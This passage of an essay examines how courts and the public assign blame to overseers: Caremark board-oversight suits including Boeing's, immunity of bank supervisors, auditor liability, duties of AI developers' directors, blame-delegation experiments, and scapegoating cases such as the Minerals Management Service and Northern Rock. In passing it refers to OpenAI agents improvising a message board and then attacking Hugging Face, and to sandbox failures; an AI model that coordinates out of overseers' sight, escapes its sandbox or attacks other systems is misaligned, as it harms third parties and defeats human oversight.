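The claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue without asking the board only if they give specific reasons to doubt that it could decide impartially, for example because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders must give these reasons before they can demand evidence from the other side, so they rely heavily on minutes and other records that Delaware law lets them inspect.

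A board's lack of control helps it most under the causation requirement. A board that never asked about safety may have acted in bad faith, but it did not cause the loss if asking would have changed nothing.

### Boeing's second lawsuit

After the crashes, Boeing's board created a safety committee and put safety on the agenda of every meeting, and the company promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off one of its planes at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the bolts to make a repair, failed to put them back and kept no record of the removal, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

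Shareholders sued again, before the same judge. This time they could not say that the board had no reporting system, so they argued that its reports had been full of warnings. Their complaint included 95 pages on reports about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. Zurn dismissed the claims in August 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives her test for a red flag, which must reach the directors, clearly signal illegality or imminent serious harm to the company, and be closely connected to what later went wrong. For directors to be liable, they must also have consciously ignored the red flag. Larkin and colleagues point out that some of the alleged warnings had nothing to do with door plugs, and that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. According to Wachtell Lipton, even gross negligence would not have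 been enough for liability.

The judge worried that the shareholders' theory would turn extensive reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If every report of a problem became a reason to sue, directors would have a motive to receive fewer reports. But the ruling makes it easy for a board to protect itself with paperwork. The law firm Debevoise calls the decision a "practical roadmap" for boards and recommends recording each risk, its diagnosis, its owner and the company's response. A board could follow this advice without making anyone safer. Boeing's reforms after the crashes changed how its board worked, but it is hard to know whether they prevented any accidents.

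### Public supervisors

Someone who loses money because a public supervisor missed a failing bank often faces a statutory immunity, which a shareholder trying to prove a director's bad faith does not. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the Financial Conduct Authority and its staff from damages for what they do, or fail to do, in carrying out their functions, except in cases of bad faith or breaches of human rights law.

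An earlier British case shows how hard such an exception is to use. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, its liquidators and depositors sued the Bank of England, which had supervised it. Carelessness was not enough to make the Bank liable, so they had to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. The trial opened in January 2004, and the liquidators abandoned the case in November 2005.

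The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar immunity in *Peter Paul v Germany* (2004). Peter Paul and two others had deposits at a German bank that failed. Because Germany had been late in introducing the deposit guarantee that EU law required, a German court awarded them compensation up to the guaranteed amount. They also sought the rest of their money, arguing that the supervisor had been negligent. German law blocked this claim because it treated banking supervision as a duty to the public, not to individual depositors. The Court of Justice held that EU banking directives did not forbid such a rule, but it did not require countries to adopt one.

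The court noted the usual justification for immunity. A banking supervisor has to protect several interests, including the stability of the financial system. Closing a weak bank early may cause a panic and hurt depositors whom a rescue would have saved, while waiting may mean that later depositors lose more. If whichever group lost out could sue, the supervisor might choose the option with the smaller legal risk. The bank's managers caused the loss but may have no money left, so without immunity taxpayers could end up insuring everyone who dealt with a badly run bank.

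These are reasons to be cautious about liability, but they don't clearly justify excusing every careless mistake. Courts could defer to supervisors' difficult judgements between competing interests and still award damages, perhaps up to a fixed limit, for plain neglect such as never opening a file. French law takes a middle position. In 2001 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed that the state can be liable for gross fault in banking supervision.

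An overseer that is immune from damages can still be held accountable in other ways. After the investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, an independent inquiry by a former judge, Elizabeth Gloster, found that the Financial Conduct Authority had not supervised it effectively. The government then set up a scheme that gave investors some compensation. Both the inquiry and the scheme depended on political decisions that victims of a smaller failure might not be able to obtain.

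### Auditors and the expectation gap

Courts hold auditors of company accounts to a stricter standard than directors or supervisors, partly because auditors have a narrower job and charge for it as specialists. Allen quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who defended an inattentive director on the ground that directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors".

An auditor does not guarantee that the accounts are free of fraud. An English judge said in 1896 that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". International auditing standards require auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Auditors examine samples, and managers who forge documents or collude may deceive even a careful auditor.

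Many people expect auditors to search for fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver the expectation gap. Brenda Porter's 1993 study of New Zealand attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations, half to duties that the public could reasonably expect but existing standards did not require, and the remaining 16% to auditors falling short of those standards. So even when auditors are right that the public misunderstands what the standards require, the standards may still require too little.

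Courts hold auditors liable for how they conducted the audit. In 2017 an American judge found the accounting firm PwC negligent because it had not designed its audits of Colonial Bank to detect fraud. The bank had failed after a huge mortgage fraud, and the judge later awarded $625 million in damages. If PwC had run suitable tests and been deceived by clever forgeries, the loss would have been the same, but the case against the firm would have been much weaker.

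The law also limits who can sue. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty to investors who rely on the published accounts to buy its shares. Otherwise a single mistake could make the auditors liable to an unlimited number of strangers, but the rule often leaves people who were reassured by an audit unable to sue.

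### Directors of AI developers

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to society. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. But when OpenAI's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the company's mission, under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

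These duties are hard to enforce. Members of the public cannot sue a director for neglecting the public benefit. Shareholders can, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A charter's protection against damages does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, but getting the balance wrong counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise.

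The *Caremark* duty applies to these directors as well. Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, so a developer's board that received no reports on it would be in a weak legal position. A claim against OpenAI's directors would be harder to win because the company already has a safety committee. If that committee received regular reports on releases but none on internal tests, a court might regard the reporting system as flawed rather than missing, and *Marchand* cites the dismissal of a claim against General Motors in which shareholders had argued only that the system for reporting risks should have been better. OpenAI's shareholders would then have to prove that warnings about testing reached the directors and that the directors consciously ignored them.

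The committee's members also serve on the board of a charity. Because the charity has no shareholders, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the most likely to sue them for neglecting their duties on that board.

*Caremark* claims are strongest when a company is breaking the law. Larkin and colleagues explain that directors have discretion over business risks but may not disobey clear legal obligations. A board that knowingly allowed a dangerous but lawful test would be easier to defend than one that ignored a breach of a safety statute. This distinction matters more now that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

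As of late 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's directors failed in their duty to oversee the safety of its models. Meta's directors settled a derivative suit in 2025, soon after the trial began, but that suit concerned users' privacy. *Musk v. Altman* was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

The developer can be liable for ordinary negligence even if its directors are not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not only what was common in the industry. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most other tugs lacked one too, but this was no defence, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not defeat a negligence claim just by showing that other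 laboratories had similar sandbox failures.

### Auditors of AI developers

OpenAI's outside assessors work under contract, so the company could sue them for doing the work badly, within any limits the contract sets. It is less clear whether an injured outsider could sue them. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely cited rule of American tort law, covers someone who agrees to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do it carelessly, they can be liable for physical harm when their carelessness increased the danger or when people relied on them. A victim might argue that a developer skipped its own checks because it trusted the assessor's. No court appears to have applied the rule to an AI auditor, and it would not cover purely financial losses.

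A court would also have to decide what a careful AI audit involves. Financial auditors can point to detailed standards, while methods for testing AI models are still changing quickly. Kierans and colleagues think that voluntary frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could help courts define reasonable care. Until there are accepted standards, the expectation gap is likely to be wide. An assessor may report only that a model showed no dangerous behaviour in a particular set of tests, and the public may conclude that the model is safe.

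State legislators have begun to address the role of private auditors, in bills including Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813. In its early 2025 form, the California bill would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. A careless certificate could therefore have left a victim unable to recover from the developer. Laws that protect developers in this way make it more important to decide whether victims can sue the certifier instead.

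## Experiments on why people blame those without power

A court usually has to connect an overseer's conduct to a harm before holding the overseer liable, but members of the public can blame someone without making that connection. Economists and psychologists have studied how people assign blame in situations simple enough that everyone knows who controlled what. In some of their experiments, people punish someone who could not have prevented a harm, while in others they are lenient toward someone who could have prevented it but let another person decide.

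### Delegating a decision along with the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, called the dictator, could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair split, with nine points for the dictator, nine for a second player (the intermediary) and one for each of two recipients. The dictator could also delegate, in which case the intermediary had to choose between the two splits. Afterwards, one recipient could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Recipients decided in advance what they would do in each case, so the researchers also learned how they would respond to choices that nobody in their group made.

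The main version had 144 participants. When the dictator chose the unfair split directly, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from the dictator and 0.75 from the intermediary. When the dictator delegated and the intermediary chose the same split, recipients took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the intermediary. Delegating cut the dictator's punishment by about 70%, even though the dictator could have guaranteed a fair split. When other students played the game for ten rounds, recipients kept punishing in much the same way.

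Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when recipients could punish, but only 17% did when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning the dictator 5.93 points on average after punishment, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Some firms openly sell this kind of protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offers interim executives who make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership can start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

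Delegating to chance protected dictators less. In another version of the experiment, they could roll a die that had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Recipients took 2.98 points from a dictator whose roll produced the unfair split, and 4.64 from one who chose it directly.

People apparently don't treat delegating a decision to a machine as equivalent to rolling a die. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. If this is true outside the laboratory, managers who give a dangerous task to AI agents may be punished less than managers who give it to staff.

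### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a formula to explain whom the recipients punished. It makes players responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions made it more likely. Let Δᵢ be the total change in the probability of the outcome caused by player *i*'s moves. If the outcome happens, that player's share of the responsibility is:

*rᵢ = max(Δᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(Δⱼ, 0)*

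The sum covers all the players but leaves out chance, because Bartling and Fischbacher assume that only people can be responsible. If the outcome doesn't happen, everyone's responsibility is zero.

The probabilities depend on how an observer expects people to behave, so the researchers asked 32 other students to guess. On average, they thought 49% of dictators would delegate, 38% of the rest would be unfair, and 34% of intermediaries would be unfair. Someone with these average beliefs would put the initial chance of an unfair split at 36%. Delegating lowers it to 34%, so the dictator has no responsibility and an intermediary who then chooses the unfair split has all of it. Averaging over the students' individual beliefs gives almost the same result, 2% for the dictator and 98% for the intermediary.

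The responsibility measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment. The inequality of the outcome alone explained 21%, the unkindness of each player's action 29%, and the two multiplied together 37%. Adding all three to the responsibility measure raised the figure only to 43%.

The responsibility measure is a good predictor for such a simple formula, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Recipients took 1.31 points from delegating dictators, who had almost no responsibility on this measure, and 0.75 from intermediaries who had done nothing.

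### Punishing an intermediary with no good options

The formula does worse in an experiment that Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman published in 2013. *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups* (Oexl, 2012) gives the details. The 236 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, divided $20 in groups of four. A dictator could choose $5 for everyone or one of two unfair splits, both of which gave $9 each to the dictator and the intermediary, $2 to one recipient and nothing to the other.

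A dictator who delegated the decision to an intermediary ruled out the fair split. In the "choice" version, the intermediary could decide only which recipient got the $2. In the "random" version, the intermediary pressed a button and a computer picked the recipient. A recipient could then pay $1 to deduct up to $7 from the others.

The table gives the average punishment after an unfair split in both studies, in points for Bartling and Fischbacher and in dollars for Oexl.

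| Experiment | How the unfair split came about | Taken from dictator | Taken from intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Dictator delegated, intermediary chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Oexl, choice version | Dictator chose it | $2.58 | $0.95 |
| Oexl, choice version | Dictator delegated, intermediary had only unfair options | $1.92 | $1.72 |
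| Oexl, random version | Dictator chose it | $2.17 | $1.06 |
| Oexl, random version | Dictator delegated, intermediary pressed a button | $1.64 | $1.20 |

In the choice version, delegation raised the intermediary's share of the punishment from 27% to 47%. This intermediary had no responsibility under Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, because the dictator had already made an unfair split certain. The blame shifted only partly, since the dictator still lost slightly more than the intermediary.

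Recipients who got nothing and recipients who got $2 punished at similar rates and by similar amounts, which suggests that those who got nothing were not taking revenge on the person who had made that choice.

In the random version, the intermediary's punishment rose by only 14 cents, which could easily be chance. People may blame a powerless intermediary only if it makes some decision, even one that cannot make the outcome fairer. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because only 32 recipients took part in the random version, compared with 81 in the choice version.

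Oexl also asked some of the intermediaries in the choice version how much they expected delegation to raise their own punishment. They guessed 37 cents on average, while the actual increase was 77 cents. The group was too small to give much confidence in this result, but if people generally underestimate the increase, that might help explain why they accept prominent posts with little power.

All these experiments treat deductions of money as a sign of blame. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that participants may not have thought an unequal split was wrong. He instead had people read about a legislature that delegated policy to an administrative agency and rate how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency that was powerless to change the outcome than when it acted directly.

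Hill's result makes it more likely that people who delegate escape blame, but it doesn't imply that a powerless agency receives the blame the legislature avoids. In Oexl's random version, dictators who delegated lost about 50 cents less to punishment, and most of that punishment was not shifted to anyone else.

### Losing pay over the roll of a die

*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) tested whether people blame others for pure chance. In the main experiment, 304 economics students played ten rounds as either agents or principals, with a new partner each round. The agent chose either a lottery or a guaranteed payment for the principal. The experimenters then rolled a die in front of everyone, so the principal always learned what the lottery would have paid.

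The principal next divided up to $15 between the agent and another agent picked at random. The experimenters supplied the money and kept whatever the principal did not assign, so principals gained nothing by paying an agent less. A bad mood toward everybody also could not explain why a principal paid the agent less than before.

In one round, the agent could choose $12 for certain or a 25% chance of $30, which is worth $7.50 on average. Taking the $12 was clearly sensible, but principals paid these agents less if the die showed that the lottery would have won, although the principals got $12 either way. Across rounds, the difference for agents who took the certain payment was statistically significant in six of the seven rounds with enough data to test. When agents chose the lottery, principals paid them significantly less after a loss in all five rounds with enough data to test.

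Principals gave agents some credit for making a good choice, but the result of the die roll mattered more. In further versions of the experiment, with another 250 students, principals did the same even when paying the agent cost them money and when they had 25 rounds to learn.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people are applying a habit that works well elsewhere. We usually can't see how much effort someone makes for us, so it makes sense to reward good results, as in Holmström's model. People then do the same in an unfamiliar situation where they can't judge effort from results. If this is right, explaining a board's lack of control to the public may help less than the board hopes, since the principals watched the die roll and still held the result against the agent.

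Gurdal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did not blame others for uncontrollable events. There, the people being judged either could make a visible sacrifice or controlled neither the event nor their own actions. A director who gives up a well-paid seat in protest might likewise attract less blame than one who objects privately and stays.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

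In five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked undergraduates to judge medical decisions and gambles. The students rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable if you know little about how someone made it, but these students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. In the first study, almost half the participants rated the same medical decision higher when it succeeded, even though each of them judged it with both outcomes.

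That study had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 people and again found that outcomes changed the ratings. Each participant in the replication saw only one outcome. This is closer to the position of a legislature investigating a failure, which cannot compare its verdict with the one it would have given if the same decision had gone well.

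Hindsight bias is a different mistake that often has the same effect. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending judged it to have been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

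Someone with outcome bias thinks worse of a board's decision because it ended badly, even if they don't dispute what the board knew at the time. Someone with hindsight bias overestimates how easily the board could have seen the failure coming. For example, once we know that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the message board they improvised in May looks like an obvious warning. It would have been much less obvious to someone reading about it among dozens of other anomalies.

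Hindsight bias especially harms a board that pleads ignorance, because that defence depends on what the board could reasonably have found out. But a board that never asked about testing can't blame hindsight, because that omission came before the failure.

### Politicians and badly maintained streets

Delegating to the intermediary removed about 70% of the dictator's punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, but only about a quarter in Oexl's. The effect looks smaller still in a survey about public services. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, showed 1,000 people in England photographs of streets in a fictional town. The streets were in such terrible condition that participants rated their quality 9 out of 100 on average. The researchers then gave groups different information about who managed the repairs, and asked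 participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much the local politicians were to blame.

| What participants learned | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed repairs | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |
| A unit inside local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private company managed them | 77.9 |

Delegating to the internal unit reduced blame by about four points compared with politicians managing the work themselves, but gave them no advantage over saying nothing. The reduction from delegating to the private company was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the difference between the company and the unit.

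Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Cultural Replication of "Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure"*, tested the question again in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. With 3,600 participants, they found that contracting out to private firms did help politicians avoid blame. The two studies may not conflict, because James and colleagues had estimated that contracting out reduced blame by 2.7 points compared with politicians managing the work, but their sample was too small to rule out zero. Attitudes to private contractors may also differ between places and over time.

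James and colleagues measured only how much people blamed the politicians, so their experiment doesn't show whether the unit or the company took the blame instead. But it gives some reason to doubt that an AI developer could escape most of the criticism for a disaster by pointing to its safety board. Voters evidently still held politicians responsible for the streets, since even the successful form of delegation lowered blame by only about 5%. That is far less than in the laboratory games, although the scales are not directly comparable.

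### From the laboratory to the boardroom

An intermediary who chooses an unfair split harms someone directly, whereas an oversight board's fault is usually that it failed to stop managers from making a harmful choice. How much this difference matters depends on what the board could have done.

A board with no power over a decision resembles the intermediary whose dictator chose the unfair split without delegating. This intermediary gained from the harm but could not prevent it, and recipients took only 0.75 points from it. In a version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game where nobody could delegate, recipients took 0.42 points from the intermediary after an unfair split and 0.34 after a fair one. So people seem to punish a powerless bystander only a little. But the intermediary had no duty to supervise the dictator, and people may be much harsher toward a board whose stated job was to watch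 the managers.

A board that could have blocked a decision but left it to managers is more like a dictator who delegated. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that such a dictator had a chance to guarantee the fair split and gave it up, whereas a passive intermediary never had one. Recipients punished the dictator more for this, but only about a third as much as they punished the intermediary who then made the unfair choice. If the public reacts the same way, even a board with a veto may be able to excuse itself by saying it left the decision to management, and it would probably get less blame than it deserves.

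Oexl's finding applies most directly to a board that approves one of several bad options. Suppose managers ask a safety committee whether to release an unsafe model in March or May, and the committee cannot refuse both. By picking May, it may take on some of the blame for the release. The intermediaries in the experiment had to choose, but a committee could decline to pick a date and record why.

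We can also apply Bartling and Fischbacher's formula to a failure to stop someone else, although they did not test that case. Suppose managers propose a dangerous test half the time, a dangerous test that goes ahead causes a disaster half the time, and the public believes the board vetoes 60% of dangerous tests.

Before anyone acts, the public would put the chance of a disaster at 10%. That estimate rises to 20% when managers propose the test, and to 50% when the board lets the test go ahead. The board accounts for 30 points of the 40-point increase, so it gets 75% of the responsibility. Its share would be 18% if the public had expected it to veto only 10% of dangerous tests, and zero if the public knew that it had no veto.

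All three answers could describe the same powerless board, because the formula uses what observers believe about the board's powers. It therefore predicts that a board with an impressive title and little authority will be blamed heavily unless people understand how little it can do. The formula does not determine whether the board deserves that blame.

The agents in Gurdal and colleagues' experiment did not choose a harm, so that result may apply more readily to boards. A board that approves a release on good evidence may lose standing if the model then causes an accident. Principals also penalised agents for taking a certain payment when the lottery would have won, so a board that delays a model might be blamed if a competitor releases a similar one without trouble. However, those agents made a visible choice, and everyone learned what the alternative would have paid, so the experiment provides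 little evidence about how people would judge a board that never heard about a test.

The evidence on outcome bias has a similar limit, because Baron and Hershey's participants rated decisions that someone had made. Hindsight bias should matter whether or not a board acted, since it distorts people's view of what was foreseeable, which they need to judge omissions as well as decisions.

The English politicians resembled overseers more than anyone in the laboratory games did. When a private company managed the repairs, participants still rated the politicians' blame at 77.9 out of 100. But these politicians had chosen the company and controlled the budget, so the participants may have been right to blame them. Participants might have blamed a committee less if it could only read the company's reports.

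## Scapegoating of supervisory bodies

In the laboratory games, everyone could see who controlled what. After a real disaster people argue about it, and some of those assigning the blame may have helped to cause the disaster. An overseer is a scapegoat if it gets more blame than its contribution warrants and others who contributed benefit. Contributions are hard to measure, though, so it helps to look at the remedy as well. That gives a test with three parts:

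1. The overseer gets more blame than its contribution warrants.
2. Others who contributed get off more lightly as a result.
3. The remedy leaves the cause of the failure in place.

The first two parts define scapegoating, while the third is only evidence of it. If a government abolishes an agency without addressing what made the agency weak, it may have wanted someone to blame more than a solution, or it may have made an honest mistake about the cause.

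An overseer who did wrong can still be a scapegoat. Suppose managers bribe an inspector to ignore a leaking pipe. She deserves to lose her job, even if the managers welcome the distraction. But if they keep their own jobs because everyone is talking about her, she is also a scapegoat for their share of the blame.

A symbolic resignation is closer to scapegoating if someone else demands it and then treats it as a reason to stop investigating. Lord Carrington's resignation over the Falklands resembled scapegoating because he arguably took more blame than he deserved, his colleagues benefited, and his departure did not remove the Argentine troops. But he chose to resign, and an official inquiry still examined how the government had handled the dispute.

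### How the blame reaches the overseer

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The strategies he lists for avoiding blame include passing the buck, where a politician leaves an unpopular decision to someone else, and scapegoating, which usually comes after things have gone wrong.

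The British political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*, groups blame-avoidance strategies into three types. Presentational strategies rely on argument and public relations, as when a minister tells reporters that the regulator had assured him all was well. Agency strategies allocate formal duties so that someone else will be blamed, for example by creating a regulator at arm's length from ministers. Policy strategies choose the course of action that is easiest to defend. A government might tell companies to follow "industry best practice" so that there is no official safety limit for critics to call too low. Hood does not think all blame avoidance is bad, because arguments over blame can help establish who was responsible for what.

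An agency strategy can turn an overseer into a scapegoat. The legislature first gives it a broad public mandate, such as keeping an industry safe, because voters would consider a narrower one inadequate. It then grants the overseer only narrow powers or a small budget, because the industry objects to more and few voters check. When a disaster happens, people judge the overseer by its mandate because they haven't heard what its powers are. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula predicts the same mistake.

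The third step is that the overseer has few allies by this time. Companies rarely regret losing their regulator, and most of the people it has protected don't know that it protected them. Its staff may be unable to defend themselves in public because the evidence is confidential. The last step is that punishing the overseer causes little trouble for everyone else. Prosecuting a company takes years, may threaten jobs and can fail in court, while a minister can announce the end of an agency in an afternoon. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the US government also needed BP, which had leased the rig, to plug its own well.

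Blaming the overseer does not always protect the minister. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues studied two British exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They tested whether officials under attack respond in a predictable series of stages, and measured how each response affected the next day's level of blame. The findings fitted the theory only loosely. In the English case, the education secretary, Estelle Morris, sacked the chairman of the exam regulator and resigned within a month.

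Leaders may even do better by taking the blame. In survey experiments by Miller and Reeves (2022, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*), executives kept more public support when they accepted responsibility for a crisis than when they blamed others. A leader who tries to scapegoat an overseer may therefore gain nothing. The attempt would then fail the second part of the test, although the overseer might suffer just as much.

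### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service was an agency of the US Interior Department with about 1,600 staff. It promoted oil and gas production in federal waters, collected revenue from the companies and regulated their safety. A month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that, because these jobs conflicted, he would divide them among three new bodies.

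The agency had plainly done its job badly. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, writes that it issued deepwater drilling permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft regulations that suited them. Government investigators had also found evidence of bribery and excessive gifts. Like Salazar, Honigsberg attributes these problems to a 1982 decision to put revenue collection and safety regulation in the same agency.

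In his Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested this explanation in two ways. He first compared 144 federal agencies using the government's performance scores. Regulators that also had other jobs scored worse, and their staff were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals. But allowing for this uncertainty reduced the performance gap by only 14%.

Carrigan then examined the history of the Minerals Management Service. Its founders had foreseen the conflict between collecting revenue and regulating safety, and had put the two jobs in separate divisions. For most of the agency's life, its main problems were in revenue collection and arose because the divisions did not coordinate enough. He concluded that the conflict mattered much less than people believed, though he did not say it was irrelevant.

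He gives more weight to politics. A single division both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, so when politicians and the public wanted more oil, the agency could favour development over safety. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, similarly argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. The two jobs had been combined because the separate agencies that handled them before 1982 coordinated badly, so Salazar's reform brought back a division of labour that had already caused trouble.

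Whether the agency got too much blame depends on whom we compare it with. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) reports that the national commission on the spill called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause". BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and paid tens of billions of dollars, so the agency was hardly a scapegoat for the company.

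The Minerals Management Service looks like a scapegoat for politicians. Three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama had proposed opening more waters to drilling, and many members of Congress wanted him to go further. Blaming the agency's structure drew attention away from what politicians had asked it to do. The reorganization that followed dealt with part of the cause by separating inspectors from the officials who leased out the seabed, but the inspectors still worked for the Interior Secretary and depended on Congress for their budget. The agency deserved most of the criticism it received, but the politicians who had encouraged its leniency should have been criticized more.

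### Northern Rock and the Financial Services Authority

Northern Rock was a British bank that funded its mortgage lending largely by borrowing on the financial markets. In August 2007 it could no longer borrow there, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, had a broad mandate that included maintaining confidence in the financial system and protecting consumers.

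Unlike the overseers in the four-step account, the FSA also had substantial powers. It could have made Northern Rock hold more capital or more assets that were easy to sell. Instead, in June 2007 it allowed the bank to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed, and the bank soon announced a higher dividend. The FSA's internal auditors later found that its supervisors had kept poor records of important meetings and had planned to leave up to three years between full assessments of the bank. A House of Commons committee held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties but also concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty.

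Others had contributed to the crisis, and some of them benefited from the FSA's disgrace. Ministers had pressed for lighter regulation, and in 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting". The Treasury and the Bank of England shared responsibility for financial stability with the FSA, and the committee criticised them too. In 2010 a new government announced that it would abolish the FSA, which its political opponents had created. The Bank of England took over the supervision of banks in 2013 and ended up with more power than it had before the crisis.

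This meets the second part of the test, but the first part is doubtful because the FSA had the authority to prevent much of what went wrong. On the third part, Parliament created a new procedure for failing banks in 2009, and the FSA tightened the rules on how much cash and similar assets banks must hold. These reforms dealt with the causes of the Northern Rock crisis before Parliament abolished the FSA. It is less clear what abolition added, since many of the FSA's staff moved to its successors.

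### Overseers that did not use their power

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had even less excuse for missing the fraud of Bernard Madoff, an investment manager who paid old clients with new clients' money until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. In 2005, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent one that listed about thirty warning signs and argued that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme.

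The SEC examined and investigated Madoff several times, but its staff never checked with an independent party whether he was making the trades he claimed. In 2006 he gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for brokers, and he later said he had expected them to catch him. The clearing house could have told them that most of the shares did not exist. The SEC had the authority and information to act, and it had more than two years to do so.

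The Securities and Exchange Commission disciplined eight employees over the Madoff case but fired none of them, and Congress gave the agency new duties in 2010. The Minerals Management Service had less to do with the immediate cause of its disaster, the Deepwater Horizon spill, but was abolished within about a year and a half. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that an overseer's punishment depends on its allies and how hard it would be to replace, as well as on its fault.

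At Wells Fargo, the bank whose sales incentives Holmström criticises, employees may have opened up to 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The board of directors could have changed the incentives or dismissed the executives who set them, powers few oversight boards have. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in 2013, and the directors knew by 2014 that sales practices were a serious risk.

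The directors could fairly complain that managers had misled them. In 2015 a report to the board's risk committee mentioned about 230 dismissals for improper sales, when the true number was far higher. The directors did not learn that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people until it settled with regulators in September 2016. But a board with the power to dismiss the chief executive can insist on accurate figures, especially after reading about the problem in a newspaper. In 2018 the Federal Reserve limited the bank's growth until it improved its governance, a remedy aimed at the cause, and the bank agreed to replace four directors. The limit stayed in place until 2025.

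The dismissed employees fit the test better than the directors. Many had broken the rules, but they were mostly junior people trying to meet targets their superiors had set. For years the bank fired them while the executives responsible for the targets kept their jobs. It dropped its sales targets for branch staff only after the scandal became public.

### A board criticised for its own work

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants and recommends improvements. It cannot fine companies or order them to do anything, so blaming the board for an explosion would usually be unfair. However, much of the criticism of the board concerns how slowly it produces its reports. By 2022 it had a backlog of 17 investigations, some several years old, and companies with similar plants were still waiting to learn what had gone wrong.

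A board has far more control over its own reports than over other people's factories, but not complete control. The president fills the Chemical Safety Board's five seats with the Senate's consent, and for more than a year from 2020 the board had only one member. A fair critic would ask how many reports that member and the staff could have finished, and would blame the president and the Senate for the empty seats.

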